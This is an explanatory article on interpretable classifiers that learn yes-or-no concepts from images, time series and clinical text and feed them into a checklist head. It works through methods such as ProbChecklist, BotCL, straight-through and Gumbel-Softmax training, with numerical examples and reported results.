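# Learning yes-or-no concepts from images, time series and clinical text for an interpretable classifier

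## What concept extractors and interpretable classifiers are

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. For example, one might grade arthritis from a knee x-ray, or predict from a hospital record whether a patient will be readmitted within 30 days. For images, measurements over time and free text, developers mostly use neural networks, whose calculations involve too many numbers for anyone to follow. An interpretable classifier is one that lets a person follow and check how it gets from input to answer.

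One way to build an interpretable classifier is in two parts. A neural network, the concept extractor, turns the raw input into a short list of concepts, which are features that people should be able to understand, such as "the x-ray shows a bone spur". A much simpler rule, the head, then computes the answer from that list alone. The head can be a weighted sum, a decision tree or a logical rule. In medicine, it is often a checklist, which outputs yes when enough of its items are true.

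Zhang, Ustun and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Optimal Predictive Checklists*, fitted a checklist to hospital records that predicts readmission within 30 days if at least three of these six items apply:

- at least one admission in the past year
- at least 14 bed days
- a stay of at least 8 days
- chronic or uncontrolled pain
- mood problems in the past five years
- substance abuse in the past month

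A patient with one earlier admission, a ten-day stay and chronic pain meets three items on the checklist, so the prediction is yes. If a nurse notices that the entry about pain belongs to someone else, the count falls to two and the prediction changes to no. All of this can be done on a printed sheet. The checklist was wrong for 33.9% of the test cases, in data that the researchers had balanced so that guessing would be wrong half the time. Logistic regression, a standard weighted sum, was wrong for 33.0%, and XGBoost, a far larger model built from many decision trees, for 36.6%. Using a simple checklist barely increased the error here, partly because no method did well. The increase was much larger on a task about patients with kidney failure, where the checklist's error was 33.8% and XGBoost's was 25.3%.

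Every item on that list is already in the record, or one comparison away from it. An x-ray file has no column for bone spurs, and this is where the extractor comes in. For each concept it outputs a concept score p between 0 and 1. Comparing p with a cut-off τ gives a binary concept c, which is 1 (yes) if p is above τ and 0 (no) otherwise. A checklist over M binary concepts then gives yes when

c₁ + c₂ + … + c_M ≥ T.

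In the readmission example, M is 6 and T is 3. Suppose instead that an extractor gives four scores, 0.91, 0.62, 0.08 and 0.55, and T is still 3. With τ at 0.5, three concepts count as true and the answer is yes. Raising τ to 0.6 changes the answer to no, because the concept that scored 0.55 no longer counts as true.

### How a network learns

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. Each of its layers computes weighted sums of the numbers from the previous layer and passes them through a simple non-linear function. The output of an inner layer is a list of numbers called an embedding, which represents the input compactly. An embedding of a clinical note may hold most of what matters in the note, but no one has assigned meanings to its individual numbers.

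During training, the loss measures how wrong the network is. For yes-or-no predictions, a common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The gradient describes how much the loss would change if each weight were moved slightly on its own. Training repeatedly shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

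Gradient-based training needs smooth functions, but a checklist's count moves in whole steps. A tiny change in a weight usually leaves the count unchanged, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show which way to adjust the weight. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, describe the same obstacle for decision trees, which work well on ready-made features but do not fit into the gradient-based training of a network. The usual workaround is to train on the scores and apply the cut-off afterwards.

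Often developers want more from a model than a low loss, and they add a regulariser, a penalty that grows when the model lacks some desired property. The self-explaining neural network of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, is a clear case. This model multiplies each concept by a relevance weight that may differ from input to input, and adds up the products. Its training minimises

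prediction loss + λ · (instability penalty) + ξ · (reconstruction penalty).

The instability penalty is large when the relevance weights do not describe how the prediction responds to the concepts near a given input. The reconstruction penalty is large when a second network cannot rebuild the input from the concepts. The researchers choose λ and ξ, and setting either to zero removes its penalty. No formula measures whether a concept means something to a radiologist, so a regulariser cannot favour concepts that do.

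### Concepts with labels and concepts without

In concept-supervised training, people label the training examples with both concepts (bone spur: yes) and the task answer (arthritis: severe), and the loss penalises errors on both. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues gave this design its current name in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). They tested it on about 36,000 knee x-ray data points, for which radiologists had graded ten concepts, and on about 11,800 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. On the knees, the best bottleneck models had a typical error of 0.418 on a severity scale from 0 to 3, slightly better than an ordinary network's 0.441. On the birds, the best bottleneck model named the wrong species for 19.9% of photographs, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

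Koh and colleagues tested whether an ordinary network learns the same concepts without being trained on concept labels. They trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's internal values, to recover each concept. On the bird task, the probes were wrong about 9% of the time, compared with about 3% for the bottleneck models. On the knee task, the probes' error was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck models. In these two tasks, training the network on concept labels reduced the error in predicting concepts.

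Training an extractor on labelled concepts requires someone to annotate the examples for each concept, which nobody has done for most clinical data. The alternative is to train on the task label alone, so that the extractor learns whatever concepts help the prediction. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did this and then illustrated each concept with the few training examples that scored highest on it. For handwritten digits, one concept seemed to respond to diagonal strokes, which occur mostly in sevens, though this is a person's interpretation of a grid of pictures. Sinha and Zhang (2025) argue in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* that unlabelled concepts require no human effort and scale easily, but are low-trust because nobody controls what the extractor learns.

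Much recent work falls between the two. According to *CHOQOLATE* (2026), models trained on paired images and text remove the need to annotate every image by hand. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), an automated step labels named concepts as present or absent in a subset of the images, and the extractor learns from those labels. For clinical data, *Tree of Concepts* (2026) takes the labels from a decision tree that sorts patients into groups by explicit rules, and a network learns to reproduce the grouping. In *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations* (2026), the network first learns binary concepts from the data, and an AI model then proposes a meaning for each one. These meanings are hypotheses, and because they are proposed after training, they don't constrain what the network learns.

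### Why yes or no

A concept does not have to be binary. The knee concepts were graded, and many models pass raw scores to the head. Binary concepts are practical because a person can count them, check each one against the input, and correct them by hand.

An intervention means correcting a concept and recomputing the prediction. For example, a radiologist who sees that a predicted bone spur is a flaw in the image sets that concept to no, and the head produces a new grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the annotated values. On the knee x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. No doctors took part, so the result measures the effect of accurate corrections but not how often real users would make them.

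The bird experiment shows why the form of the concept matters. In two of the three training schemes, the head received unbounded scores, and no particular score stands for "yes, the wing is black", so the researchers had to pick one. They used a value near the top or bottom of the scores from training. When they gave the head probabilities instead, corrections worked better, but the error before any correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. With a binary concept, researchers don't have to pick a value, because the corrected value is 1 or 0. A score can also carry information beyond the concept itself, which researchers call leakage.

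Interventions can also make predictions worse. This happened to a small degree when Koh and colleagues inserted the true concept values into a knee model trained with very little weight on the concept labels in the loss, because the model's concepts no longer matched the radiologists' well. A person also has to know what a concept stands for to correct it. If an extractor has learned from the task label alone, its concepts may have no agreed true values to insert.

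### From printed checklists to learned concepts

Checklists are much older than neural networks. Zhang and colleagues trace the practice of giving every item the same weight to a 1928 study of parole, and note that expert panels still write many medical checklists by hand. Concept-based models were preceded by systems from 2009 that recognised faces and animals from named attributes. According to Koh and colleagues, end-to-end neural networks soon became more accurate than these systems, which left the impression that a model could not both use concepts and be accurate. The self-explaining networks of 2018 and the concept bottleneck models of 2020 were both attempts to combine concepts with accuracy.

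Automated checklist learning began with tabular data. Zhang and colleagues treated the choice of items and of T as an integer program, an optimization problem over whole-number choices. A solver searches for the checklist with the fewest errors and can bound how far its best checklist is from the optimum. They used this method to produce a short screening form for post-traumatic stress disorder. The full questionnaire has 20 questions and can take more than ten minutes. The learned version has eight yes-or-no items, flags a patient who answers yes to four or more, and agreed with the full form for 90.9% of test patients. The method needs either Boolean (true-or-false) items or a set of candidate thresholds for creating them.

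Makhija, de Brouwer and Krishnan (2022), in *Learning predictive checklists from continuous medical data*, let the solver choose the thresholds as well. They tested this on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using intensive-care records in which about 37% of patients had the condition. Recall, the share of actual sepsis cases that the checklist caught, rose from 0.12 with thresholds fixed at the average to 0.40 with learned ones. Accuracy rose only from 63.0% to 63.7%, and always predicting "no sepsis" would have scored 62.8%. Part of the reason may be that the researchers reduced each patient's hourly measurements to a mean, a standard deviation and a last value to fit them into a table, which discards any sudden rise or fall in between. The method still could not handle images or surgical videos, and Makhija and colleagues proposed putting a neural network in front of the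 checklist as the next step.

Two years later, the same three researchers, Makhija, De Brouwer and Krishnan, took that step in *Learning predictive checklists with probabilistic logic programming* (2024). Their system, ProbChecklist, puts concept extractors in front of a checklist and trains them on images, time series or clinical text using only the task label. Other researchers have kept to items that people can read from the start. In *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026), agents based on language models build checklists from simple thresholds, ratios and short combinations of conditions.

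### The four-digit test

No real medical dataset comes with a known true checklist, so Makhija and colleagues made an artificial one. Each example consists of four images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, and there is one rule per image:

| Image | The rule holds if the digit is |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 |
| 3 | 4, 5 or 6 |
| 4 | 6, 7, 8 or 9 |

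The task label is positive if at least three rules hold. The sequence 4, 7, 5, 2 satisfies the first three and is positive, while 4, 7, 1, 2 satisfies two and is negative. The dataset has 10,500 examples for training, 4,500 for validation (choosing settings such as τ) and 2,500 for testing. During training, the extractors receive the images and the task label, but not the digits or any information about which rules hold.

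If all ten digits were equally common, the rules would hold with probabilities 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, and at least three would hold in 20.5% of cases. The actual share of positives is 20.44%, so a model that always outputs "no" is right 79.56% of the time but finds no positive cases. When Makhija and colleagues applied the earlier integer-programming method to embeddings from a pretrained image network, it had exactly this accuracy and a recall of zero. Accuracy on this test is therefore meaningful only to the extent that it exceeds 79.56%.

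The test is useful because the right concepts are known, so researchers can check a model's concepts against the four rules separately from scoring its predictions. A model may produce the same answers with a different set of concepts, a problem known as a reasoning shortcut. Makhija and colleagues acknowledge that interpreting a readable checklist depends on interpreting its concepts. "A stay of at least 8 days" has a fixed meaning because someone defined it before the fitting began. But a concept that a network has learned from x-rays or heart-rate curves is an unnamed number between 0 and 1, so a clinician can add up the ticks correctly without knowing what any of them stands for.

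## Training a network to give yes-or-no answers through a checklist

Because a checklist's count changes only in whole numbers, its gradient is usually zero. Suppose an extractor gives three concepts the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, with τ at 0.5 and T at 2. Two concepts count as true, so the checklist answers yes. If the correct answer is no, training should lower one of the first two scores. But as the second score falls from 0.6, the loss stays the same until the score reaches 0.5, then drops suddenly.

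The effect of a network weight on the loss is a product of four slopes: how much the loss changes with the answer, the answer with the binary concepts, each binary concept with its score, and the score with the weight. A checklist compares each score with τ and the count with T, which makes two of these slopes zero almost everywhere, so the product is zero too. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) gives this as the reason neural networks moved from hard-threshold units to units with a smooth curve.

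During training, the remedies all replace the step function with something that has a usable slope. They differ in how closely the trained model matches the checklist that people will read.

### Smooth scores and a penalty on undecided ones

The last layer of an extractor produces an unbounded number a, which the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−a)) converts to a score p between 0 and 1. The slope of this curve is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.99. The usual workaround is to train on the scores and apply the threshold τ only afterwards. This requires no extra components, but the training doesn't account for the threshold. For example, a head that adds up the three scores above gets 1.7, which is below 2, so it answers no, but it answers yes once the threshold is applied to the same scores.

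One method that Makhija and colleagues used for comparison learns a threshold μ for each measurement x by taking the sigmoid of (x − μ)/T, where T is called the temperature. Lowering the temperature makes the sigmoid steeper and closer to a step, which reduces the mismatch after training. But a steep sigmoid is flat everywhere except near its threshold, so the gradient disappears again for most measurements.

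Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, kept the smooth scores and added a penalty on values in the middle. Their system, BotCL, learns visual concepts from class labels alone. Its quantisation loss is the average, over all images and concepts, of

(|2p − 1| − 1)².

This penalty is four times the squared distance from a score to the nearer of 0 and 1, so it is 0 at either end and reaches its maximum of 1 at 0.5. The scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 give penalties of 0.04, 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.28. Minimizing the penalty pushes scores above 0.5 up and scores below 0.5 down, whether or not the concept is present. If a score starts on the wrong side of 0.5, only the rest of the loss can move it across.

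Wang and colleagues gave this penalty a weight of 0.1 in the total loss. When they raised the weight, accuracy fell. They think this happened because nearly binary scores lose extra information that the scores had been carrying, such as how much of the image a concept covers. They add that an extreme weight may make the gradients vanish, which would be expected if most scores sit at the flat ends of the curve that produces them. Even a well-chosen weight only encourages binary scores, so a checklist would still need a final threshold to turn them into yes-or-no answers.

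### Straight-through gradients and random sampling

Another option, the straight-through estimator, uses the hard answers during training and changes only the gradient. The network applies the cut when it computes its answer, but when the software computes gradients, it treats the cut as if its output equalled its input, which gives a slope of 1 instead of 0. Bengio and colleagues credit the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton.

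Training and the final model then use the same yes-or-no values, but the gradient is biased, meaning wrong on average and not merely noisy. Bengio and colleagues note that it has the right sign for a single layer of yes-or-no units, but that this is not guaranteed once it passes through more layers. In their small experiment on handwritten digits, 2,000 such units switched parts of a network on and off. The straight-through version had a test error of 1.39%, the lowest of the seven networks they compared. The best network without random yes-or-no units had 1.60%.

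According to *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025), some researchers use the name for the crude replacement of the slope by a constant, while others use it for an estimator that they derive for units that answer yes at random with a given probability.

Random answers are also the basis of a method that two groups found independently. Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*, and Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, started from a way of drawing a random yes with probability p. Draw a number u evenly between 0 and 1, compute the noise log(u/(1 − u)), and add it to log(p/(1 − p)). The answer is yes if the sum is positive, which happens with probability exactly p. This is still a step, so they replaced it with a sigmoid:

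soft answer = sigmoid((log(p/(1 − p)) + noise) / temperature).

If p is 0.6 and the random draw u is 0.3, the two terms are 0.41 and −0.85. Their sum is −0.44, so the hard answer is no. The soft answer is 0.39 at a temperature of 1 and 0.01 at a temperature of 0.1. The soft answer has an ordinary slope with respect to p because the noise does not depend on the network's weights.

Jang and colleagues explain that low temperatures give nearly binary answers but gradients that vary widely from one draw to the next, while high temperatures give steady gradients but answers far from yes or no. They usually started with a high temperature and gradually lowered it, without reaching zero. They also proposed using the hard answer in the forward pass and the soft answer's gradient in the backward pass. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) applies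 this method to simulations of random reactions. The simulation stays exact, and the gradients, though biased, worked well enough to fit the models.

An older method, the score-function estimator, doesn't need a slope for the step. The network draws random answers, and training makes answers that led to a low loss more likely. The resulting gradient estimate is right on average but very noisy. Bengio and colleagues had to use a learning rate 100 times smaller for the yes-or-no part of their network than for the rest.

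Jang and colleagues compared these methods on two tasks with handwritten digits. In one, a network with two layers of 200 yes-or-no units predicted the lower half of a digit from the upper half. In the other, a network compressed each digit into 200 yes-or-no values and rebuilt it. The numbers are losses, so lower is better:

| Training method | Predicting the lower half | Compressing and rebuilding |
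|---|---|---|
| Score function | 72.0 | 112.2 |
| Straight-through | 58.9 | 116.0 |
| Gumbel-Softmax (soft answers) | 58.5 | 105.0 |
| Gumbel-Softmax (hard forwards, soft backwards) | 59.3 | 111.5 |

Soft sampling did best on both tasks, though it only narrowly beat straight-through on the first. Neither task involves concepts that people have to read, so the comparison covers only optimisation.

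Sampling estimates an average over all the possible yes-or-no combinations. Maddison and colleagues remark that computing the average directly is always better when a program can do it. A program can do this for a dozen or so concepts feeding into a checklist, but not for hundreds of units feeding into a further network.

### The probability that at least T concepts are true

ProbChecklist computes this average exactly. Makhija and colleagues read each score as the probability that its concept is true, and they treat the concepts as independent for a given input. During training, the model outputs the probability that at least T concepts are true. This probability changes smoothly with the scores, unlike a count of ticks.

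The approach comes from probabilistic logic programming, which combines uncertain facts with strict rules. In an example from Makhija and colleagues, a neighbourhood has a 0.2 chance of an earthquake and a 0.1 chance of a burglary, and either event sets off an alarm. Mary has a 0.4 chance of being at home, and if she is at home when there is an alarm, she calls the emergency station. The program adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of facts that lead to a call under the rules. An alarm has a probability of 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28, so a call has a probability of 0.28 × 0.4 = 0.112. DeepProbLog, a 2018 system, extended this method by letting neural networks supply the probabilities of the facts. In ProbChecklist, the facts are the concepts, and the rule is that the answer is yes when at least T of them are true.

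For the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 with T = 2, four of the eight possible combinations lead to a yes:

| Concepts that are true | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.108 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.432 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.072 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.012 |

They add up to P(yes) = 0.624. Training then minimises the negative log-likelihood

loss = −[y · log P(yes) + (1 − y) · log(1 − P(yes))],

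where y is 1 if the correct answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The example has a loss of 0.47 if the correct answer is yes and 0.98 if it is no. Makhija and colleagues print the formula without its minus sign. Minimising it in that form would make the correct answer as unlikely as possible, so this must be a slip. Elsewhere in the paper they call the loss binary cross-entropy, which is the version with the minus sign.

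Splitting the calculation by whether the third concept is true shows the gradient. If it is true, a yes requires at least one of the other two, which has a probability of 0.96. If it is false, a yes requires both, which has a probability of 0.54. So P(yes) = p₃ × 0.96 + (1 − p₃) × 0.54, and the slope with respect to p₃ is 0.96 − 0.54 = 0.42. Raising p₃ from 0.2 to 0.3 raises P(yes) from 0.624 to 0.666.

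The value 0.42 is also the probability that exactly one of the other two concepts is true, which is the only case in which the third concept decides the answer. The slope for any concept is the probability that exactly T − 1 of the others are true, which is 0.56 for the first concept and 0.74 for the second. The exact probability therefore gives the largest slope to the concept most likely to decide the answer. Straight-through training with a smooth comparison of the count with T would give all three concepts the same slope, because each tick adds one to the count.

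The calculation assumes that the concepts are independent, which they may not be. Suppose two concepts both depend on whether the same faint shadow in an x-ray is real. Each has a score of 0.5, and T is 2, so both must be true for a yes. The calculation gives a yes with probability 0.25, but if the concepts are always true or false together, the correct probability is 0.5. The model could still learn to give correct answers by adjusting its scores, but the scores would no longer be accurate probabilities for the individual concepts.

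### Avoiding the list of combinations

The number of combinations doubles with every concept, from 65,536 for 16 concepts to more than a billion for 30. To save time, Makhija and colleagues computed the full list once and kept it in the memory of a graphics processor with 48 gigabytes. They report that this works up to about M = 30. At one byte for each concept in each combination, the list for 30 concepts takes about 32 gigabytes, and the list for 31 would take about 67. The growth in combinations was the main reason they limited their hospital experiments to ten measurements per patient and at most three concepts per measurement. To handle more concepts, they suggest approximations such as sampling a subset of the combinations.

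No approximation is necessary for a checklist, because the answer depends only on how many concepts are true and not on which ones. The number of successes in a series of independent coin flips with unequal odds follows the Poisson-binomial distribution, and a short recursion computes it exactly. Let q(k) be the probability that exactly k of the concepts considered so far are true. Before any concept, q(0) is 1. Each new concept with score p then updates the list:

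new q(k) = (1 − p) · q(k) + p · q(k − 1).

There are two ways to have k true concepts after the new one. Either there were already k and the new one is false, or there were k − 1 and the new one is true. For the three scores in the example, the lists are:

| After the concept with score | q(0) | q(1) | q(2) | q(3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | | |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.54 | |
| 0.2 | 0.032 | 0.344 | 0.516 | 0.108 |

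The last row gives P(yes) = 0.516 + 0.108 = 0.624, the same as before. The calculation takes about M² multiplications, or roughly a thousand for 30 concepts. It uses only multiplication and addition, so standard software can also compute its gradient. The limit of about 30 concepts therefore comes from how Makhija and colleagues programmed the sum, not from the objective itself. A much longer checklist would still be slow for a person to work through.

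The limit probably also made training slower than necessary. With 16 concepts, training on the four-digit test took about 2,770 seconds. The integer-programming method was still searching when it reached its one-hour time limit.

### Accuracy on the four-digit test

On the four-digit test, a model that always answers no is right 79.56% of the time. Makhija and colleagues gave each image its own small network with four concepts, for 16 concepts in total. Because T is a whole number, gradients can't adjust it, so the researchers chose it by comparing results. T averaged 8.4 over the repeated runs.

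| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProbChecklist | 96.8% | 0.917 | 0.929 |
| Network with logistic regression | 95.0% | 0.914 | 0.836 |
| Network with a small neural network as head | 94.7% | 0.895 | 0.835 |
| Pretrained network with integer-programming checklist | 79.6% | 0 | 0 |

ProbChecklist and logistic regression have nearly equal precision, which is the share of yes answers that are correct. They differ in recall, with ProbChecklist missing about 7% of the positive cases and logistic regression about 16%. The small neural network's result varied by more than four percentage points between runs, so it may not be worse than either.

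Logistic regression can imitate any checklist by giving every concept the same weight, so its lower score is more likely due to how it was trained than to a limit on what it can represent. The checklist's training objective assumes that the label depends on a count, which is true of this dataset. On real data, nobody knows whether the outcome has that form.

One correct concept per image would be enough to predict every label in this dataset, because the researchers made the labels using a checklist with one rule per image and T = 3. Yet ProbChecklist did much worse with one concept per image than with four. Makhija and colleagues conclude that a single concept is inadequate to capture all the signal in an image, but the extractors evidently failed to find the correct concepts. With 16 concepts, four per image, and a T of 8 or 9, the model reaches high accuracy using a different checklist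 from the one that produced the labels.

### Soft scores and hard answers

ProbChecklist trains on probabilities but gives people a checklist of binary concepts. Makhija and colleagues measured how much performance is lost in this conversion by comparing two versions of the model. The soft version answers according to P(yes), while the hard version thresholds every score at τ and counts the concepts that pass.

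| Concepts per image | M | T | Soft accuracy | Hard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 86.0% | 72.6% |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 96.9% | 92.8% |
| 3 | 12 | 7 | 97.1% | 96.5% |
| 4 | 16 | 8.4 on average | 97.0% | 96.8% |
| 5 | 20 | 9.4 on average | 97.0% | 96.7% |

With one concept per image, converting the soft checklist to a hard one lowers accuracy by more than 13 percentage points, leaving it below the 79.56% achieved by always answering no. Recall rises from 0.41 to 0.98, while precision falls from 0.81 to 0.43, so the hard checklist answers yes far too often. For example, if four concepts each score 0.55 and T = 3, the probability that at least three are true is 0.39, so the soft answer is no. But all four scores are above a τ of 0.5, so every concept gets a tick and the hard answer is yes. A very high τ would have switched off every concept and brought accuracy back to about 79.56%,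 so the researchers can't have chosen τ to maximize accuracy in this case.

The opposite error is also possible. With T = 1, three scores of 0.45 give a soft yes with a probability of 0.83, but no ticks after the cut. This happens because the soft version adds up weak evidence from several concepts, while the cut rounds each score before counting.

The gap nearly closes with three or more concepts per image, probably because with 16 concepts the count for a typical example lies further from T, so one or two wrongly rounded scores do not change the answer. The extra concepts make the hard checklist more accurate, but they give a reader 16 items to interpret when four rules would be enough. On a sepsis task, the conversion changed accuracy by less than three points in either direction, though neither version's accuracy was far from that of always predicting no sepsis.

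Extra concepts also allow a model to assign a high probability to an answer when its concept scores are not close to 0 or 1. If all 16 concepts have a score of 0.8 and T is 8, P(yes) is 0.9985 and the loss is close to zero, so training barely moves the scores closer to 1. Raising the cut from 0.75 to 0.85 would then switch all 16 concepts from on to off. Adding a penalty like BotCL's could make such a model less dependent on τ.

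Makhija and colleagues report that accuracy depended strongly on the cut-off τ. With four concepts per image and T = 9, accuracy was 96.6% at τ = 0.6 and 97.2% at 0.5, but only 63.9% at 0.4. At 0.4 the checklist found every positive case, but only 36% of its yes answers were correct. This suggests that many scores lay between 0.4 and 0.5, so a small shift in the cut-off within that range changes many ticks.

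These figures may be unreliable. Raising τ can only switch concepts off, so for a single trained network with a fixed T, recall can't go up as τ rises. But the published recall rises from 0.930 at τ = 0.5 to 0.949 at τ = 0.6. The rows may come from separately trained networks, in which case they mix the effect of τ with chance differences between training runs. The results for τ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75 are also internally inconsistent. With 20.44% of the examples positive, their precision and recall imply accuracies of about 61% and 78%, but the printed accuracies are 38% and 71%.

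Accuracy also depended on T. With τ at 0.5, it was 91.8% for T = 8, 97.2% for T = 9, 96.4% for T = 10 and 81.4% for T = 12. Because T is part of the objective, properly testing another value requires retraining the extractors. Changing τ takes only a moment, and the researchers recommend choosing it on validation data to suit the application. A screening test, for instance, might use a lower τ to miss fewer cases.

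### Trees, weighted sums and logical rules

The same method works for any head that people can write as a logical rule. In a two-layer decision tree, the first concept determines which of two further concepts gives the answer. If p₁ is the score of the first concept, p₂ the score of the one that applies when the first is false, and p₃ the score of the one that applies when it is true, then

P(yes) = (1 − p₁) · p₂ + p₁ · p₃.

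With the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, this gives 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.24. The hard tree also gives the answer no, because the first concept is true and the third is false. The slope is 0.9 for p₃ but only 0.1 for p₂, because the tree rarely reaches the second concept. Training therefore improves a branch slowly when few examples reach it.

Makhija and colleagues found that trees trained this way often contained concepts that were always true or always false. They added penalties that favour even splits and different concepts at different nodes. On an artificial task with two digits, the penalties raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.88 to as much as 0.93. This measure is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. A checklist made of three trees reached only 0.65 on a related task, where the model had to find the concepts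 in all three trees from a single label. The researchers tested trees only on artificial data because of the computation required.

A weighted sum is easier to train than a checklist because it has a slope everywhere. BotCL, for example, multiplies each concept score by a learned weight for each class and adds up the results. These weights let important concepts have more influence than they could in a checklist, but a reader then has to compute a weighted sum instead of just counting.

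Neither head can express every rule. In a checklist, an extra tick can never turn a yes into a no, so no checklist over the concepts "sphere" and "cone" can mean "exactly one of the two". A weighted sum with a single cut-off can't express this rule either, because if each concept alone passes a positive cut-off, both together do too. Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues (2026), in *LogicCBMs*, therefore added a layer of learnable logical operations after the concepts. They tested it on generated images whose classes followed known rules, such as a sphere or a cone but not both. In the preprint version, *LogicCBMs* (2025), the learned rules matched the true ones in the tests of this "exactly one" type. An extractor that learns its own concepts could avoid the checklist's limit by learning "exactly one of the two" as a single concept, but the logic would then be inside the neural network, where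 a reader of the checklist can't see it.

Entropy-based logic networks produce a logical formula for each class. *Entropy-Based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2022) measures the relevance of each concept by the size of the weights that lead away from it. The method converts the relevances into shares that add up to 1, then multiplies each concept by its share divided by the largest share. The loss includes the entropy of the shares, which is lower when one share dominates than when all are equal, so training favours formulas with few concepts. For three concepts, the entropy is 1.10 for equal shares and 0.64 for shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

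After training, the method drops the concepts with small shares, converts the rest to true or false using a cutoff of 0.5, and records which combinations result in a yes. It joins the true and false concepts in each combination with "and", then joins the combinations with "or" to make one formula. The network correctly predicted whether intensive-care patients would recover in 79.1% of cases, compared with 77.5% for a decision tree and 77.8% for an ordinary neural network. These differences are within the margin of error.

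The formula summarizes the network, and the two do not always agree. Barbiero and colleagues report that they gave the same answer in 99.9% of cases for bird photographs but only 79.1% for intensive-care patients, so a doctor following the formula would have disagreed with the network in about one case in five. ProbChecklist does not have this problem, because it discards the soft model after training and uses the hard checklist to make predictions. The checklist's measured accuracy therefore includes any loss from the conversion.

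Other logic heads store the rule in different places. *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (2024) describes a model that stores a set of learned logical rules and applies one of them exactly to each input. People can inspect all the rules before using the model, but a neural network selects which one to apply. In *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (2025), the head consists of layers of "and" and "or" operations on concept probabilities. Learned weights between −1 and 1 determine which concepts enter each operation.

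Makhija and colleagues posted ProbChecklist as a preprint in November 2024, and no journal or conference version seems to have followed. The framework behind it is still used in medicine. *Deep probabilistic logic programming for diagnostic reasoning from incomplete information* (2026) applies DeepProbLog to stroke detection, with neural networks that turn sensor data into uncertain facts. To test whether fewer rules would be enough, the researchers listed the probabilities their program assigns to a range of artificial people, then used a second system, ProbFOIL 2, to learn a new set of rules from that list.

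## Concepts learned from images

In the four-digit test, each extractor received a small picture of a single digit. Photographs are harder because a concept, such as a bird's wing, can appear anywhere in the frame and at any size. Extractors for photographs therefore usually score the concept at every position and then summarise those scores in one number. The software can also overlay the position scores on the photograph to show where the concept scored highest.

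### From photograph to concept scores

BotCL, the system of Wang and colleagues that penalises undecided scores, learns a fixed number of concepts, usually 50 for photographs.

A standard image network first converts the photograph into a feature map, a 7 by 7 grid with 128 numbers describing the content at each position. Every concept has a prototype, a list of numbers learned in training. Two small networks transform the prototype and the description of each position, and BotCL takes the dot product of the results. The dot product is large where the position matches the prototype. A sigmoid turns it into an attention value between 0 and 1, so each concept has 49 attention values per photograph.

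The *Supplementary Materials of Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (2023) explain that concepts compete for each position in images of handwritten digits, because two concepts rarely share a place in a black-and-white stroke. They don't compete in photographs, where a patch of plumage can have a notable colour, texture and shape at once.

The concept score is

p = tanh(a₁ + a₂ + … + a₄₉),

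where the a's are the attention values and tanh is a curve that starts at 0 and levels off at 1. One position with full attention gives a score of 0.76, and three give 0.995. But an attention of only 0.02 at all 49 positions also gives 0.75, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the concept is in any particular place. The linear head then reads the 50 scores.

### Why class labels are not the only training signal

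With no concept labels available, Wang and colleagues gave the concept scores a second job during training. They tried two versions.

The first is a reconstruction penalty like the self-explaining network's, measured as the squared pixel difference between the image and a second network's redrawing of it from the concept scores. This suits digits because a 7 almost always has its sharp corner at the top right, so the second network can learn where to draw the corner when its score is high. A score for "yellow head" doesn't specify where the head is, which way the bird faces or what is behind it, so 50 such scores are not enough to redraw a photograph.

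The second version, contrastive comparison, asks only that images of the same class have similar concepts. BotCL rescales each score to run from −1 to 1, multiplies the scores of two images concept by concept, and adds up the products to get s. The loss for the pair is

−log sigmoid(s) if the classes match, and −log(1 − sigmoid(s)) if they differ.

Suppose two images agree fully on three concepts and disagree on a fourth. Then s is 2 and the sigmoid is 0.88, which gives a loss of 0.13 if the birds belong to the same species and 2.13 if they don't.

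The accuracies follow the expected pattern:

| Model | 200 bird species | 200 ImageNet classes | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.731 | 0.786 | 0.988 |
| Self-explaining network | 0.642 | 0.673 | 0.985 |
| BotCL with reconstruction | 0.693 | 0.720 | 0.983 |
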